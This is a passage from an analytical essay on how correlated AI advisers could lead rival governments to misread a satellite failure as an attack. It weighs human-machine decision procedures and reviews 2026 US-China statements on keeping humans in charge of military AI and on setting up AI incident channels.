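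Asking for a probability instead of a single answer also helps, because a 55% chance of an attack is a reason to call in the engineers and wake the defense minister, but not to bomb anyone. It doesn't help if both advisers are wrong and answer 95%. Officials also have to consider which precautions the rival can see. Moving aircraft out of range may be an easy precaution against a third country, but it may also lead B's adviser to conclude that A is about to attack.

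### Whether officials would believe the machine

An adviser's misreading becomes the government's only if officials accept it. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of other kinds of decisions, in which people sometimes trusted an AI's bad choices and sometimes rejected its good ones. It also cites a meta-analysis in which people working with an AI often did worse than the better of the two would have done alone.

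Those studies weren't about officials in a crisis, who may have minutes to decide and may have to defend the decision for years. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil is widely used, but that doesn't show whether it has changed anyone's mind about a threat. Betts found that leaders often dismissed correct estimates from human analysts, so they could well ignore a machine too, even when it is right.

Even moderate doubt among officials would make a double misreading much less likely. Suppose officials in each capital accept seven in ten mistaken alarms, independently of officials in the other. With correlated advisers, the chance that both governments misread the satellite failure falls from 54% to 27%, while the chance that only one does rises from 11% to 31%. This is safer overall if a double misreading is at least as dangerous as a single one. But if officials couldn't tell mistaken alarms from correct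 warnings, they would also dismiss three in ten correct warnings.

### Letting people judge first

One way to keep an official from simply following the adviser is to ask for the official's judgment before showing the adviser's. Berger and colleagues' "hybrid confirmation tree" turns this into a procedure. A person and a machine each answer a yes-or-no question separately. If they agree, that answer is final. If they disagree, another person breaks the tie. When everyone's errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is:

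h × m + h × (1 − m) × h + (1 − h) × m × h

Here h is the chance that a person is right, and m is the chance that the machine is right. The terms cover the cases in which the first person and the machine are both right, only the first person is right, and only the machine is right. In the last two cases, the tiebreaker also has to be right.

Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on six existing datasets of human and machine judgments. Two were on geopolitical forecasting, and one of those used a language model's forecasts on 422 questions. The others covered skin cancer, deepfake videos and whether people would be arrested again. In all six, the procedure was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments.

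But it was less accurate than the machine alone in all six. A ministry that cared only about average accuracy would do better to follow the machine every time. Using the procedure in a crisis would have to be justified by accountability, or by the rare questions where the machine is much worse than usual.

The procedure is also weak on those questions. Suppose an official misreads the satellite failure 40% of the time and the adviser 60%, independently. The formula gives a 55% chance of a correct reading, which is better than the adviser alone (40%) but worse than the official alone (60%). In 24% of cases, the official and the adviser agree on the wrong answer, and the process ends without another look. If the official errs only when the adviser does, they agree on the wrong answer in 40% of cases.

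Berger and colleagues consider it unlikely that people and machines would both be wrong more often than right. That is reasonable for a whole dataset, but in a novel crisis both may be. In five of their six datasets, people agreed with each other more than with the machine, so a machine can add variety that another person wouldn't. But an official who has already read the adviser's summary adds much less variety.

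A government can also make the procedure more cautious by raising the probability the machine must report for its answer to count as "attack". At the highest setting, the machine's answer is always "no attack", so the government concludes there has been an attack only if both people see one. If the two people err independently and each mistakes 40% of accidents for attacks, false alarms fall to 16% of accidents. But if each recognizes 90% of real attacks, they both recognize the same attack only 81% of the time. This setting also takes the machine out of the decision, which may be what a government wants before it launches missiles.

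### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On November 20, 2026, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military AI decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

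The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions. The claim that the two leaders agreed on military decisions comes from Bessent's remarks to CNBC. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

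The US and Chinese leaders set a narrower precedent at a 2024 meeting in Lima, where they agreed that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. But both countries declined to join a broader declaration on military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, as Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reported.

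Human involvement would stop a machine from launching an attack on its own, but it wouldn't prevent a shared misreading. In the satellite example, people make every decision, and both governments can still believe that the other has attacked. Whether those people can catch the mistake depends on their having evidence that didn't come through the adviser and enough time to look at it.

The agreements from Xi's September visit to Washington are better documented. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the White House and China's State Council. Both announce a dialogue on AI risks and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, though the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of "AI".

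On November 10, Bessent was still describing the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

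A satellite failure that two advisers misread might not count as an incident involving a model, since the software would be working normally. A memorandum on crisis communications between the Chinese and US militaries, also promised in September, fits the case better. China's foreign ministry announced that the two sides would sign it but gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

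Either line could help in a double misreading. A could tell B that A's adviser has called the failure an attack, that A's officials doubt it, and that B's adviser may be making the same mistake. B would have reason to be suspicious, because an attacker could send the same message to gain time. Data from A's dead satellites would be harder to fake. B's officials would also more readily believe the message if they had already dealt with the people sending it. This is a good reason for the "habit of talking" that Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call for in *Before the first AI crisis*.
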